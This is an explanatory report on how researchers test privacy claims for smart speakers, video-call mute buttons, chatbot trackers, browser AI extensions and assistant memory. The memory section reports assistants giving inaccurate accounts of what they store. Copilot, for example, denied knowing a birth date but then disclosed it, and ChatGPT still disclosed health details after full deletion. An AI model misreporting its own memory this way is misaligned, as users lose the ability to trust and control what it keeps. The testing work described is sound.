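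An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to see the current label, the current label with its help page, or a rewritten label, and then ask everyone to make the same predictions. If the help page made no difference, telling users to read it would be poor advice. If the rewritten label improved predictions by itself, the provider could fix the problem just by changing the label. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 54% to 70%.

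## Testing whether a device listens when it should not

A voice assistant that responds to its name has to process sound all the time to detect it, so testing whether the device is "listening" reveals little. Testers can check the narrower claims that audio leaves the device only after someone says the wake word (such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri") and that none leaves while the microphone is off.

### How a wake word works

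Most assistants follow roughly the same steps.

1. The device holds the last few seconds of sound in a short buffer, which it constantly overwrites.
2. A small program on the device, the detector, scores how closely the sound resembles the wake word.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the device lights up and starts sending audio to the company's servers, often including what was in the buffer.
4. The server checks the first words again and can drop the request if the wake word is missing.

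Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a detector that turns each instant of sound into probabilities for different speech sounds, then combines these over time into one confidence score. No threshold on that score perfectly separates the wake word from everything else. A high threshold makes Siri fail to respond to some people calling it, while a low one makes it wake for phrases that sound similar.

Unwanted recording can happen without anyone intending it, because false activations are hard to avoid when the detector has so many chances to make a mistake. If it makes ten judgments a second, or 864,000 a day, an error rate of one in a million would still wake the device by mistake nearly once a day, in a home where people might call it only ten times a day.

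Companies also choose how many mistakes to accept. If a phrase narrowly misses Siri's threshold, the phone briefly becomes more sensitive in case the user tries again. MacRumors' *Apple Says 'Hey Siri' Detection Briefly Becomes Extra Sensitive* (2017) quotes Apple saying that this makes Siri easier to use "without increasing the false alarm rate too much".

The server's check can stop the assistant from answering a false activation, but by then the audio has left the home. An additional check on the device could prevent the upload.

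### Playing television to smart speakers

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues ran the most thorough of the early laboratory tests, reported in *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020). They put smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Google and Harman Kardon in a soundproofed cabinet and played them 134 hours of Netflix shows, containing about a million words. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The shows provided hundreds of voices, and the subtitles showed when a character had said a wake word.

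They looked for activations in three places. A camera filmed the speakers' lights, which show that a speaker has activated. A router recorded the speakers' network traffic, which suggests that a speaker is sending audio. The Amazon and Google accounts listed the recordings that each company had kept.

The speakers encrypted their traffic, so the researchers could see its timing, volume and destination but not its content. To learn what an upload looked like, they recorded each speaker's traffic during a week of silence, then asked the speaker a short question at least 135 times. They set the cut-off for identifying an upload halfway between the highest peak during silence and the lowest peak during a question.

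| Speaker | Highest idle peak (KB/s) | Lowest peak during a question (KB/s) | False activations found by both camera and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home Mini | 41.7 | 50.5 | 100% |
| Amazon Echo Dot | 8.9 | 15.5 | 95–98% |
| Harman Kardon Invoke | 9.7 | 17.4 | 81% |
| Apple HomePod | 145.9 | 6.9 | Almost none |

The method failed for the HomePod because the speaker's ordinary background traffic could be far heavier than the traffic from a voice request. Anyone testing a speaker this way first needs to record its traffic while it is idle, because without that baseline a burst of traffic is very weak evidence that the speaker is listening.

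The study's best-known figure, up to 0.95 false activations an hour, is a worst case that matches the result for one Echo Dot, set to the wake word "Echo", during the teen drama *Riverdale*. Across all 12 shows, the Invoke speaker did worst in the American laboratory, with 54 distinct false activations in 134 hours of material, or about one every two and a half hours. Echo Dots set to "Alexa" activated by mistake less often.

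Most false activations were short, but about a tenth of the HomePod's lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough for around 22 words at the shows' average pace. Some triggers resembled the wake word, such as "Hey, Charity" for "Hey Siri" or "head coach" for "Echo", but others sounded nothing like it. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of secret wake words or deliberate recording.

The account log was almost complete. The camera caught four false activations that the log did not show, and in three of them the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. That is too few to suggest large-scale hidden recording, but a user who checks only the log could miss some uploads.

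When the researchers replayed clips that had activated the speakers, most did so again less than a quarter of the time, so a single replay without an activation is weak evidence that a clip won't trigger the device. Some clips that had often activated the Echo Dots in November 2019 rarely did so in February 2020, possibly because Amazon's system had adapted to the voices. Such results can go out of date within months, and these are for products that are now several generations old.

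Two other studies from the same period used different methods. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) used a light sensor attached to each speaker and separated triggers that stayed on the device from those that also reached the cloud, which the light alone can't show. *LeakyPick* (2020) played individual dictionary words to an Echo Dot, ten times each in the final round, to find those it mistook for "Alexa". Testing single words makes the cause of a mistake easier to identify, but playing television gives a better idea of how often mistakes happen in a living room.

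### Repeating the test with the microphone off

To check a mute button, a tester can turn the microphone off and play the same material again, adding the real wake word many times. The speaker should not light up, send a burst of traffic or add anything to the log. The tester should then turn the microphone back on and keep watching, in case the device stored audio and uploads it later.

If the speaker never activates during 134 muted hours, the true rate is probably below one activation every 45 hours, by the same rule of three used for counting trials. The muted result is much more convincing if the same speaker misactivated dozens of times with the microphone on.

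Even a perfect result would not rule out a device that turns speech into text and sends only the text. A traffic test designed to find audio would probably miss the text because there is so little data. At the pace of the television shows, an hour of dialogue comes to roughly 47 kilobytes of text, about as much as the Echo Dot could send in five or six seconds at its peak idle rate.

If the mute button cuts power to the microphone, an engineer can open the device and confirm this by measurement. Otherwise, as *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) points out, users have to trust the manufacturer's implementation. Unplugging the speaker avoids the problem, but users can't use it while it is unplugged.

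### What video-call apps did while muted

On a computer, researchers can sometimes read data before an app encrypts it. Yang, West and colleagues (2022), in *Are You Really Muted?*, did this for video-call software. They first surveyed 223 users. Half thought their usual app could access the microphone while they were muted, but 173 said it should have access only when they were in a meeting and unmuted.

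The researchers then traced microphone data through ten video-call products on Windows, macOS, Linux and the Chromium browser. In the browser versions, muting cut off the sound completely. Most of the installed apps kept access to the microphone but seemed to check only its status, for example to warn people who were talking while muted. The team couldn't determine what Microsoft's Teams and Skype did. Cisco's Webex read raw audio the same way whether or not the user was muted.

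About once a minute, Webex sent Cisco statistics that closely followed the volume in the room, but not the audio itself. To see what these statistics could reveal, the researchers played videos of activities such as cooking, typing and vacuum cleaning, collected more than 180 hours of the resulting data, and trained a classifier on about a quarter of it. On data from other videos, the classifier identified which of six activities was playing with about 82% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The test used one room and one activity at a time, so accuracy would probably be lower in a noisy home.

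Cisco promised in a privacy document that Webex did not "monitor or interfere with your meeting traffic or content". The promise that matters to most users is the word "mute", and Webex fell short of it, although a strict reader could argue that volume statistics aren't content. Cisco was working on the problem by February 2022, after the researchers reported it.

Yang and colleagues caught only one app sending anything derived from sound while muted, and it sent statistics, not the audio itself. Later summaries have overstated this finding. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025), for example, cites it as showing that various apps access and even transmit background audio while muted.

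### A setting that Amazon removed

Until 28 March 2025, American owners of three Echo models could select "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With the setting on, the speaker converted requests to text itself and sent Amazon the transcript. Amazon withdrew the option as it prepared to launch Alexa+, its generative AI assistant, and told customers that the new features depended on cloud processing. Amazon said very few people had used the setting.

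Amazon moved those users to "Don't save recordings", a setting that sends their audio to Amazon, which promises to delete it after processing the request. This promise is much harder to check than the earlier one. An outsider could use a router to look for audio leaving an Echo that was supposed to keep it at home, but can't confirm that Amazon has deleted a recording. Some users may also doubt the promise because in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them.

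Meta made a similar change in April 2025, when it told owners of its Ray-Ban AI glasses that they could no longer opt out of having their voice recordings stored, although they could delete recordings afterwards or turn off the wake phrase. Glasses are harder to test than speakers because the sounds around them change throughout the day and they usually send their data through a phone, where it mixes with the phone's other traffic.

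People recorded by an AI meeting recorder may not control its settings. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, a man who was not an Otter.ai customer accused the company of recording him in a meeting without his consent and using such recordings to train its models. To check a recorder's pause button, a tester could join a call as a guest, read out one canary name while the recorder is running and another while it is paused, and then search the host's transcript for both. If only the first appears, the pause button kept the second out of the transcript, though the company may still have received the audio.

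### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

False activations also led to two large class actions in California. In *Lopez v. Apple*, filed in 2019, Siri users alleged that their devices had recorded private conversations without a wake word and that Apple had shared recordings with outside contractors. Some also said they had seen advertisements for things they had only talked about, including Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants.

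Apple agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing, and said it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles. Payments to claimants began in January 2026.

The case against Google, also from 2019, made similar allegations about its Assistant, including that Google had used accidentally recorded speech for advertising. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million, again without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when the parties filed it.

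Neither settlement establishes what happened to any particular recording. In laboratory tests, speakers with Siri and Google Assistant did activate by mistake, which supports the first part of the complaints. Those results don't support the claim about advertising, which needs a different kind of test.

### Do spoken words lead to advertisements?

Someone who talks about running shoes and then sees an ad for them may have searched for shoes the week before, or noticed one ad among hundreds. To rule out these explanations, researchers need a comparison account that is identical except for what people say near the device.

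Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an invented interest, such as fashion or pets. They installed 50 popular skills (Alexa's equivalent of apps) on each speaker and spoke commands to them. A tenth speaker had no skills and received no commands. The researchers then visited the same websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show ads to that account.

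Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids, but talking to them did. Typical bids for the nine accounts with interests were about two to five times those for the comparison account, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The study's often-cited figure of bids up to 30 times higher compares the highest bids for the health account with the average for the comparison account, and health was one of the three accounts without a significant overall difference.

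Amazon's own files supported the main result. When the researchers requested their data, the company's list of interests for the fashion account included "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care". Iqbal and colleagues found that Amazon had not clearly disclosed this use of Alexa activity before their research.

But every command in the experiment was deliberate, so the researchers showed that what people ask Alexa to do can affect the ads they see, not that Alexa listens to their conversations to choose ads. Dubois and colleagues also mention an earlier study that looked for phone apps secretly recording and sending audio, and found none.

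### The company that claimed to listen

In 2023, the American marketing company Cox Media Group began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. The company said the service used AI to pick out useful conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers, as many people suspected companies did. "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," its website said. Its sales pitch included the question "Where do you want us to listen?" A business could choose an area, for example within 10 or 20 miles, and receive a weekly list of people who had talked about needing its product.

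The advertising website correctly explained that a phone must always listen for its wake word, then claimed that Cox's technology partner could collect and analyse what people said. But a wake-word detector that checks sound on the phone does not give a marketing company access to that sound.

According to the FTC's August 2026 complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data. Cox bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The geographic targeting was also false, because the lists covered people across the country and only a fraction of them lived near the business that had paid.

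Cox's staff told customers who had doubts that the data came from 570 sources, including Alexa, Google and Samsung, and that voice made up 40% to 50% of the behavior it tracked. In a separate complaint against Cox's supplier, *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*, the FTC alleges that MindSift wrote the replies to sceptical customers. The precise numbers probably made the claims more believable, but they were not evidence that anyone had recorded anything.

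Cox also claimed that the people it supposedly overheard had "opted in" by accepting the terms of service of various apps. The FTC rejected this, saying that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to the use of voice recordings from inside people's homes. The agency added that Active Listening would have broken the law even if it had worked as advertised.

Testing phones could not have uncovered all this. A tester might have recorded a phone's traffic for months and found no sign of audio going to Cox, but believers could have answered that the data took another route. Finding out what Cox sold meant tracing the email lists back to the data brokers. The complaint's claims remain allegations, which the companies neither admitted nor denied when they settled. The complaint also covers only this service, so it can't show that no other company listens. But Cox's advertisements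 are no longer good evidence that phones listen to their users.

Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two partners, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, agreed to pay $25,000 each. The money is for the businesses that bought the service, since they were the ones deceived. *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, counts this as the FTC's thirteenth case since 2024 over false or exaggerated claims about AI.

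The final orders ban the three companies from misrepresenting their use of voice data or people's consent to it. They last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight over fake AI* (2026), and require the companies to keep any evidence that contradicts their advertising claims for five years. The orders define voice data to include transcripts as well as audio, so the ban would still apply if a company turned speech into text.

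## Testing whether chats reach advertisers and analytics companies

Typed chats are easier to follow than speech because a chatbot's web page sends much of its data from the user's own browser, where a tester can record it. In 2026, three research groups recorded this data and searched it for traces of their own chats. All three found that ordinary web code passes parts of some chats to advertising and analytics companies.

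### How a tracker picks up a chat

When a user sends a message like the hotel request, the chatbot typically gives the conversation its own web address and a title, such as "Hotel near Lyon hospital", which often appears in the browser tab. If the page contains a tracker such as Google Analytics or Meta's Pixel, the tracker reports a "page view" that by default includes the page's address and title, and therefore often a summary of what the user wanted to know.

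Some sites expose even more. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) found in *Penny for Your Prompts* that You.com puts the prompt in the page address, so any tracker that collects the address gets the whole prompt.

Session-replay tools copy the visible page so that a site's designers can watch how people use it. One of them, Microsoft Clarity, reads the text on the page and in its input boxes. On two sites, Bekos and colleagues saw it capture the prompt from the input box before the chatbot had created a title for the chat.

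Trackers often also receive something that identifies the user, such as a cookie or a hashed email address. Hashing turns the address into a fixed string of characters. Nobody can simply turn the string back into the address, but a company that already has the address can compute the same string and recognise the user.

Bekos and colleagues found that the trackers used the same generic methods as on any other website, so chats can reach advertisers and analytics companies without anyone deciding to share them.

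### One question about pregnancy tests

Jazlan and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 chatbots and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent Clarity the prompt and parts of the answer as readable text. Genspark also passed the full prompt to Google Maps to display a map.

According to the study, 15 chatbots shared the chat's address or identifier. That count appears to include Gemini, which contacted only domains Google owns, so 14 may be the fairer number.

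A chat's web address usually reveals less than its text, but this depends on who can open the address. LeakyLM, a preliminary report from the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, found that anyone with the link could read a guest's chat on Grok, while ChatGPT and Claude kept chats private unless the user shared them. Even a company that can't open a chat can use the identifier in its address to connect several pieces of data about that chat.

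Eight of the 20 privacy policies described the kinds of companies that receive data but did not name the ones that Jazlan and colleagues observed. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but left out Clarity, the one that received readable conversations. Claude and OpenRouter listed many of the third parties on their sites and described what data those companies receive.

### Private chats did better than their notices promised

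Seven of the 20 chatbots had a private mode: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen and Mistral. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated the same prompt in each, only three outside companies (Datadog, Mapbox and Google) still received requests, and none of them received chat content or the user's identity.

The drop in the number of companies makes this result more convincing, because a tracker that never contacts its owner can't leak anything, while an active one that sent nothing sensitive during the test might send something sensitive later. When the researchers tested these seven products, private mode protected users who wanted to keep a health question away from advertisers.

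The result is limited because each private mode got one session with one prompt, and the three chatbots that sent readable text to Clarity had no private mode to test. The researchers also started recording only when the private chat began. Claude's ordinary page sends the user's name and email address to Intercom, a customer-support service, as soon as it loads, so someone who opens Claude and then switches to incognito may already have shared both.

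The notices for private chats don't promise to block trackers, so a provider could add a tracker to its private mode at any time without violating them.

### Why one prompt can miss a leak

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots between 6 and 20 May 2026. Twenty-five were general-purpose and 17 specialised in health, law or education. In each session, the researchers created an account, asked a harmless question, asked a more sensitive one in a new chat, and then moved between the two chats.

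They found that 21 chatbots leaked conversation titles to trackers and nine leaked prompts word for word. The specialised chatbots were no safer. Eight of the 17 leaked titles and five leaked prompts. One prompt that leaked from a health chatbot began, "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". On 15 of the 21 chatbots that leaked titles, a single company received both the user's email address and something from the conversation, though not always with an identifier that directly linked the two.

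To find out what triggered the leaks, the researchers used a modified browser that logs what each script on a page reads and sends. They tried five actions separately on nine of the general-purpose chatbots.

| Action | Chatbots that leaked a title or prompt |
|---|---|
| Submit a prompt | 6 of 9 |
| Open an earlier chat | 9 of 9 |
| Delete a chat | 1 of 9 |
| Scroll through an answer | 4 of 7 |
| Click an unrelated button | 4 of 7 |

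Timing explains most of the difference between the first two rows. When a user submits the first prompt, the tracker may report the page view before the chatbot has written a title. If the user later opens that chat from the history, the tracker reports another page view, which now includes the title. A tester who sends one prompt and stops recording would miss the title being reported on three of the nine.

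In the Writesonic chatbot, deleting a conversation caused a new page view, which sent the conversation's title to Google Analytics.

Longer sessions can also miss leaks. Bekos and colleagues reported only titles leaking from Genspark and ChatOn, where Jazlan and colleagues had found full prompts. The sites may have changed between the two studies, or the teams' methods of searching the traffic may have detected different data. The type of account may matter too. ChatGPT and three other chatbots leaked at least ten times as much to trackers when the tester had registered with a Gmail address, but with only one session for each type of account, the difference could be chance.

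The researchers kept every chatbot's default settings and accepted all cookies, so they didn't test private modes or other cookie choices. Some of their results also went out of date quickly, because ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study and TheLawGPT changed its tracker's configuration after the researchers reported the leak.

### The claim about Perplexity's Incognito mode

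On 31 March 2026, a Perplexity user from Utah sued Perplexity, Meta and Google in a federal court in California. PPC Land's *Lawsuit claims Perplexity shared AI chat data with Google and Meta secretly* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that even paying users who turned on Incognito "still had their conversations shared with Meta and Google". The complaint alleges that the shared data included opening prompts, email addresses and links to the chats. It also alleges that, for users without a subscription, these links let outsiders open the whole conversation.

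This seems to directly contradict what Jazlan and colleagues found in private chats, but the two findings may describe different periods. LeakyLM reports that Perplexity had stopped using the Meta Pixel by 3 April. Jazlan and colleagues cite web pages from late April, so they probably tested Perplexity after the change.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Result for Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
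| The complaint | Filed 31 March 2026 | Guests and account holders, including Incognito | Alleges that prompts, chat addresses and emails went to Meta and Google |
| Jazlan and colleagues | About April 2026 | One prompt in a normal chat and one in a private chat | No chat content to third parties in either; a hashed email to a marketing company in the normal chat |
| Bekos and colleagues | 6–20 May 2026 | Several actions in normal chats | Not among the chatbots that leaked titles or prompts |
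| LeakyLM | Published May 2026 | Different accounts, cookie choices and privacy modes | Chat addresses containing words from the first question went to Datadog |

The measurements don't fully agree. LeakyLM reports that Perplexity always sent Datadog the chat address, including up to about 30 characters of the user's first question, but Jazlan and colleagues found no words from their prompt going to a third party. A search for the complete prompt, like the one Bekos and colleagues ran, could miss a shortened version.

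Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a spokesman for Perplexity, one of the defendants, as saying the company had not received a lawsuit matching the description. Meta and Google, also defendants, did not say whether they had received the chats. Meta pointed to its rule against advertisers sending it sensitive information, and Google said businesses using its tools are responsible for informing their users.

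The plaintiff, David Noel, withdrew the suit on 1 May, before any defendant had filed an answer, PPC Land (2026) reported. He withdrew it without prejudice, so he can file it again. No court examined the evidence for the allegation, and the withdrawal doesn't show that it was false. If it was true, Perplexity's Incognito mode may still have kept its promise, which concerned only saved history. But many users would reasonably expect a mode called Incognito to keep their questions from Meta.

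### What a browser test cannot see

The complaint also alleges that Perplexity used Meta's Conversions API, which lets a company's servers report user activity to Meta. Data sent this way does not appear in the browser's traffic, and an ad blocker can't stop it. No result from Jazlan and colleagues or from Bekos and colleagues could rule out such sharing.

The page sometimes contains clues to this hidden traffic. LeakyLM examined a configuration file that Claude's website loads in the browser, which indicated that Anthropic's servers would forward certain events to 11 outside services, including advertising systems run by Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn. The configuration allowed the user's email address through but blocked the conversation title. On Grok, the third message in a session triggered a report containing the chat's web address and title, so a test that stopped after one prompt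 would have missed it. The report went to a server set up to pass it on to Meta and TikTok.

A configuration file is better evidence of what a company set up than of what its partners received. To check what an advertising company received, a tester could request the data it holds on the test account, as Iqbal and colleagues did with Amazon. If that data included a chat event that the browser never sent to the company, the event probably came from the chat provider's servers. Getting no data back would be weaker evidence that nothing was sent, because the company might have received the event without linking it to the account.

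LeakyLM also tested cookie banners. Refusing non-essential cookies stopped Claude's Meta Pixel and the forwarding to the 11 services. On Grok, it stopped the connections to Meta and TikTok, but Google Analytics still received chat titles, as it did on ChatGPT for logged-in users of the free version. These refusals blocked less than many people would expect. California has already punished companies whose website opt-outs failed.

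The LeakyLM report is less convincing about private modes. According to its question-and-answer page, the exposure applied "regardless of whether you used private or incognito mode", which conflicts with the private sessions that Jazlan and colleagues recorded. LeakyLM's tables give no separate results for private chats, and the phrase could refer to the browser's incognito window, which does not stop a website from loading trackers. Jazlan and colleagues' result is the better evidence until someone publishes recordings that contradict it.

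In a critique also titled *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner (2026) argues that the report's framing is too dramatic, because a leaked address could have opened a conversation only on Grok and in some Perplexity configurations. The original report acknowledges that it has no evidence of trackers reading conversations. But whether an address opens the conversation matters less when the tracker also receives the conversation's title, as Google Analytics did on ChatGPT.

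### The suits against OpenAI

The next suits targeted OpenAI. Saje Lim, a Californian, sued on 5 May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's website sent users' queries to Meta and Google (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google*, 2026). Lim dropped the case without prejudice on 13 May, according to the court docket cited by the blog p4sc4l (2026). Another Californian, Amargo Couture, filed a similar suit the same day.

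Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), written for Couture, describes the mechanism. In its example, a user asks who won the Super Bowl in 2005, and the question becomes the title of the browser tab. The Meta Pixel then allegedly sends the topic to Meta with cookies that contain the user's Facebook ID. Google allegedly receives the topic too, along with a hashed email address.

These allegations have more independent support than the one about Perplexity's Incognito mode. In the same month, Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT sending conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, and LeakyLM reported titles going to Google Analytics. Both teams used their own accounts, so their results can't show what happened to Couture's chats, but they found the mechanism she describes.

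OpenAI argued in August that Couture had consented by accepting terms and a privacy policy which "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports. By then Couture had amended her complaint to quote OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally", according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). The judge tentatively scheduled a hearing for 2 November.

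The dispute is partly about whether to judge OpenAI's promise by the wording of its policies, as OpenAI argues, or by what its marketing leads people to expect, as Couture argues. A recording of browser traffic can show that a title was sent to Meta, but not whether the user agreed to that.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes another proposed class action, which concerns people at outside companies who read chats and does not depend on trackers.

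### AI assistants inside the browser

Some people use AI through a browser extension, an add-on that can summarise web pages or answer questions about them. An extension may be able to read every page the user opens. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the most popular AI extensions by recording their network traffic during visits to private pages, such as a university health portal and student records.

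All but one of the extensions relied on remote servers to produce their answers, and some contacted those servers without the user asking for anything. They sent part or all of the page. Merlin also collected what the user typed into forms, including a social security number entered on the US tax agency's website, and sent the user's questions to Google Analytics. Two others, Sider and TinaMind, sent identifiers for the chat and the user to Google's analytics services.

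Extensions often have to send a page to their own servers, because a remote model can't summarise a page it hasn't received. It is less clear why they need to send a user's question to Google Analytics to answer it, or why they need a number the user is typing into a tax form.

A browser extension with access to every page could also read a private chat on ChatGPT or Claude, because private mode changes what the chatbot's provider does but doesn't affect other software in the browser. Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. Anyone testing a chatbot should therefore start with a browser that has no extensions, then repeat the test with extensions people actually use.

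## Testing whether memory can be seen, switched off and erased

Providers keep an assistant's memory on their own servers, so testers can't find out what it contains by recording traffic from a phone or browser. They can instead read the memories the product displays, request a copy of the account's data, or question the assistant, but these methods often give different results.

### How assistants remember

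An assistant can save facts, search old chats, or rely on a summary that the provider's software compiles in the background from many chats. On paid plans, Claude shows its searches of old chats as a step in the conversation. ChatGPT's newer memory continually updates a background summary, and Gemini generates what Google calls "personalized insights" from past chats.

Summaries are the hardest of the three to check because they may not contain the user's own words. In the hotel request, "the night before my scan" could become "has been dealing with a health problem", and a search for "scan" would miss it. Of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, and about half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions.

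Products also differ in how much of their memory they show and in what happens to it when the user deletes a chat.

| Assistant | What the user can see | Effect of deleting a chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that OpenAI says may omit details, or a list of saved memories | Saved memories can survive |
| Claude, current version | A list of topics that Anthropic says is complete | Memory entries survive |
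| Claude, older version | A summary that Anthropic says is complete | The chat's content leaves the summary within 24 hours |
| Gemini | Past chats | Gemini stops using the chat to personalise answers |

The two rows for Claude come from Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which covers both versions. In the older version, deleting a chat also cleared the memory, so someone who still relies on that would now leave the memory in place.

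OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't list individually. A missing detail there is therefore a stated limitation, but a detail missing from Claude's list would contradict the promise that users can "see exactly what Claude remembers".

A data export can show what an assistant has saved, so testers don't have to rely on the assistant's answers. Dash and colleagues found ChatGPT's memories by searching users' exports for traces of the internal tool that saves them. This method may not work for other products. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that its researchers found no memory field when they exported their own Claude and Gemini data, although Anthropic says its exports include all memory data.

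### Switching memory off

To test the off switch, a tester can mention the tortoise Pellworth Oriel in an ordinary chat and confirm that the assistant recalls it in a new one. The tester then turns memory off, asks about the tortoise in another new chat, turns memory back on and asks once more. If the assistant can't recall the tortoise while memory is off but can once it is back on, the switch hid the memory without erasing it. Anthropic promises this behavior for "Pause memory", but it would break the promise that "Reset memory" permanently deletes everything.

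Chats held while memory is off need a separate canary. Anthropic says Claude won't add these chats to memory after the user turns it back on. ChatGPT may add them if they are still in the history, so finding the canary in memory could be a failure in Claude but documented behavior in ChatGPT.

Testers can also easily turn off the wrong setting. Claude has one switch for memory and another for searching past chats. In ChatGPT accounts with two memory switches, turning off saved memories also turns off recall from old chats, but turning off recall leaves the saved memories in place.

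OpenAI also makes an exception for safety, under which ChatGPT may use some earlier context in rare, high-risk situations even with memory off. A tester who planted an invented history of self-harm might trigger this exception and wrongly conclude that the memory setting doesn't work, so a harmless invented fact, such as one about a tortoise, is a better choice.

Temporary chats avoid some of these problems, but Xu and colleagues point out that the user has to choose that mode at the start, so it can't protect something already typed into an ordinary chat.

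### How *FORGETMENOT* questioned five assistants

The broadest published test of assistant memory is *FORGETMENOT*, by Jarin, Le and Markopoulou. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal details, including a home address, a blood type, a favorite food and a history of drug use.

A program then used free accounts to tell these details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In one set of conversations, the invented person revealed details while asking for ordinary help, such as writing an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other set, the person pasted in text that contained personal details and language about remembering, then asked for help with the text. The researchers recorded about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

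The researchers questioned the assistants with all memory intact, after deleting the chats but keeping the saved memories, and 48 hours after deleting both.

The direct questions asked whether the assistant remembered a particular detail and, if so, what it was. Some indirect questions asked for help with a task that required the detail, and others pressed the assistant for an immediate answer. The indirect questions sometimes revealed more. Copilot, for example, denied knowing one person's date of birth when asked directly but disclosed it when asked indirectly.

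The main measure is the leakage rate, the share of answers that contain the correct planted detail:

leakage rate = answers that reveal the detail ÷ all answers.

Each assistant got three direct questions about each of the 83 details for each of the two people, or 498 questions for each set of conversations. If 133 of the answers reveal the correct detail, the leakage rate is 133 ÷ 498, or 26.7%.

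The researchers counted a detail as stored if it appeared at least once, either in the visible list or in an answer to a direct question. A detail that came up in only one of six answers therefore counts fully as stored but adds little to the leakage rate.

### What the visible list left out

After the ordinary conversations, the researchers deleted the chats but left saved memories in place. They then found evidence that ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 details, including 91% of the health details, and that Claude had stored 26, the fewest. The table shows how many details appeared with each method.

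| Assistant | Visible list | "What do you remember about me?" | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more of the 83 details than the visible list did. Asking the assistant generally what it remembered revealed little more than the list, and for ChatGPT and Claude it revealed less. Users who rely on the general question could easily conclude that an assistant has much less information about them than it does.

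The average gap depends heavily on Copilot and Gemini, whose visible lists were empty, so everything they revealed counted towards it. For the three assistants that displayed something, the average was 13.6 points.

Another, less troubling explanation for Gemini's result is that it was slow to stop using deleted chats and had no permanent hidden store. Google says that Gemini builds its memory from past chats, and that deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it. The researchers didn't have the option to delete all of Gemini's memories, so they used the same deletion steps for the third state as for the second. Yet the leakage rate for direct questions fell from 10.3% to zero. The main difference between the two states may have been the 48-hour wait.

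Claude's gap of zero is misleading in the opposite direction, because the list and the specific questions each produced 21 details, but not the same 21. The researchers counted 26 stored details, so the questions must have revealed five that were missing from the list. Those omissions would contradict Anthropic's promise of a complete list, but there are so few that judging errors could explain them.

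The totals also show that ChatGPT may still have a detail stored even if it doesn't mention it when asked. It had stored 67 details but gave only 59 of them in response to the specific questions. The other eight appeared only in the list or in its general account.

The assistants stored more details when the invented users pasted in text, even though those users wanted help only with the text. The number rose from 33 to 54 for Copilot and from 26 to 39 for Claude. Users who paste in emails or documents may want to check the memory list afterwards, though it may not show everything.

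### What remained after deletion

The most worrying results come from the third state. The table gives leakage rates for direct questions. "Before" means the chats were gone but the saved memories remained.

| Assistant | Before, ordinary conversations | After full deletion, ordinary conversations | After full deletion, pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
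| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Deletion barely changed Copilot's leakage rate in the ordinary conversations, but cut it from 33.3% to 1.9% with pasted text. There is no obvious reason why deletion should depend so much on how a person first mentioned a detail. A fault on particular accounts, or a change to Copilot during the two months of testing, seems at least as likely an explanation.

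ChatGPT's result was more consistent. After every chat and saved memory had been deleted, it still disclosed a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and one person's estrangement from their parents. Most people would expect ChatGPT to stop bringing these up after such a deletion.

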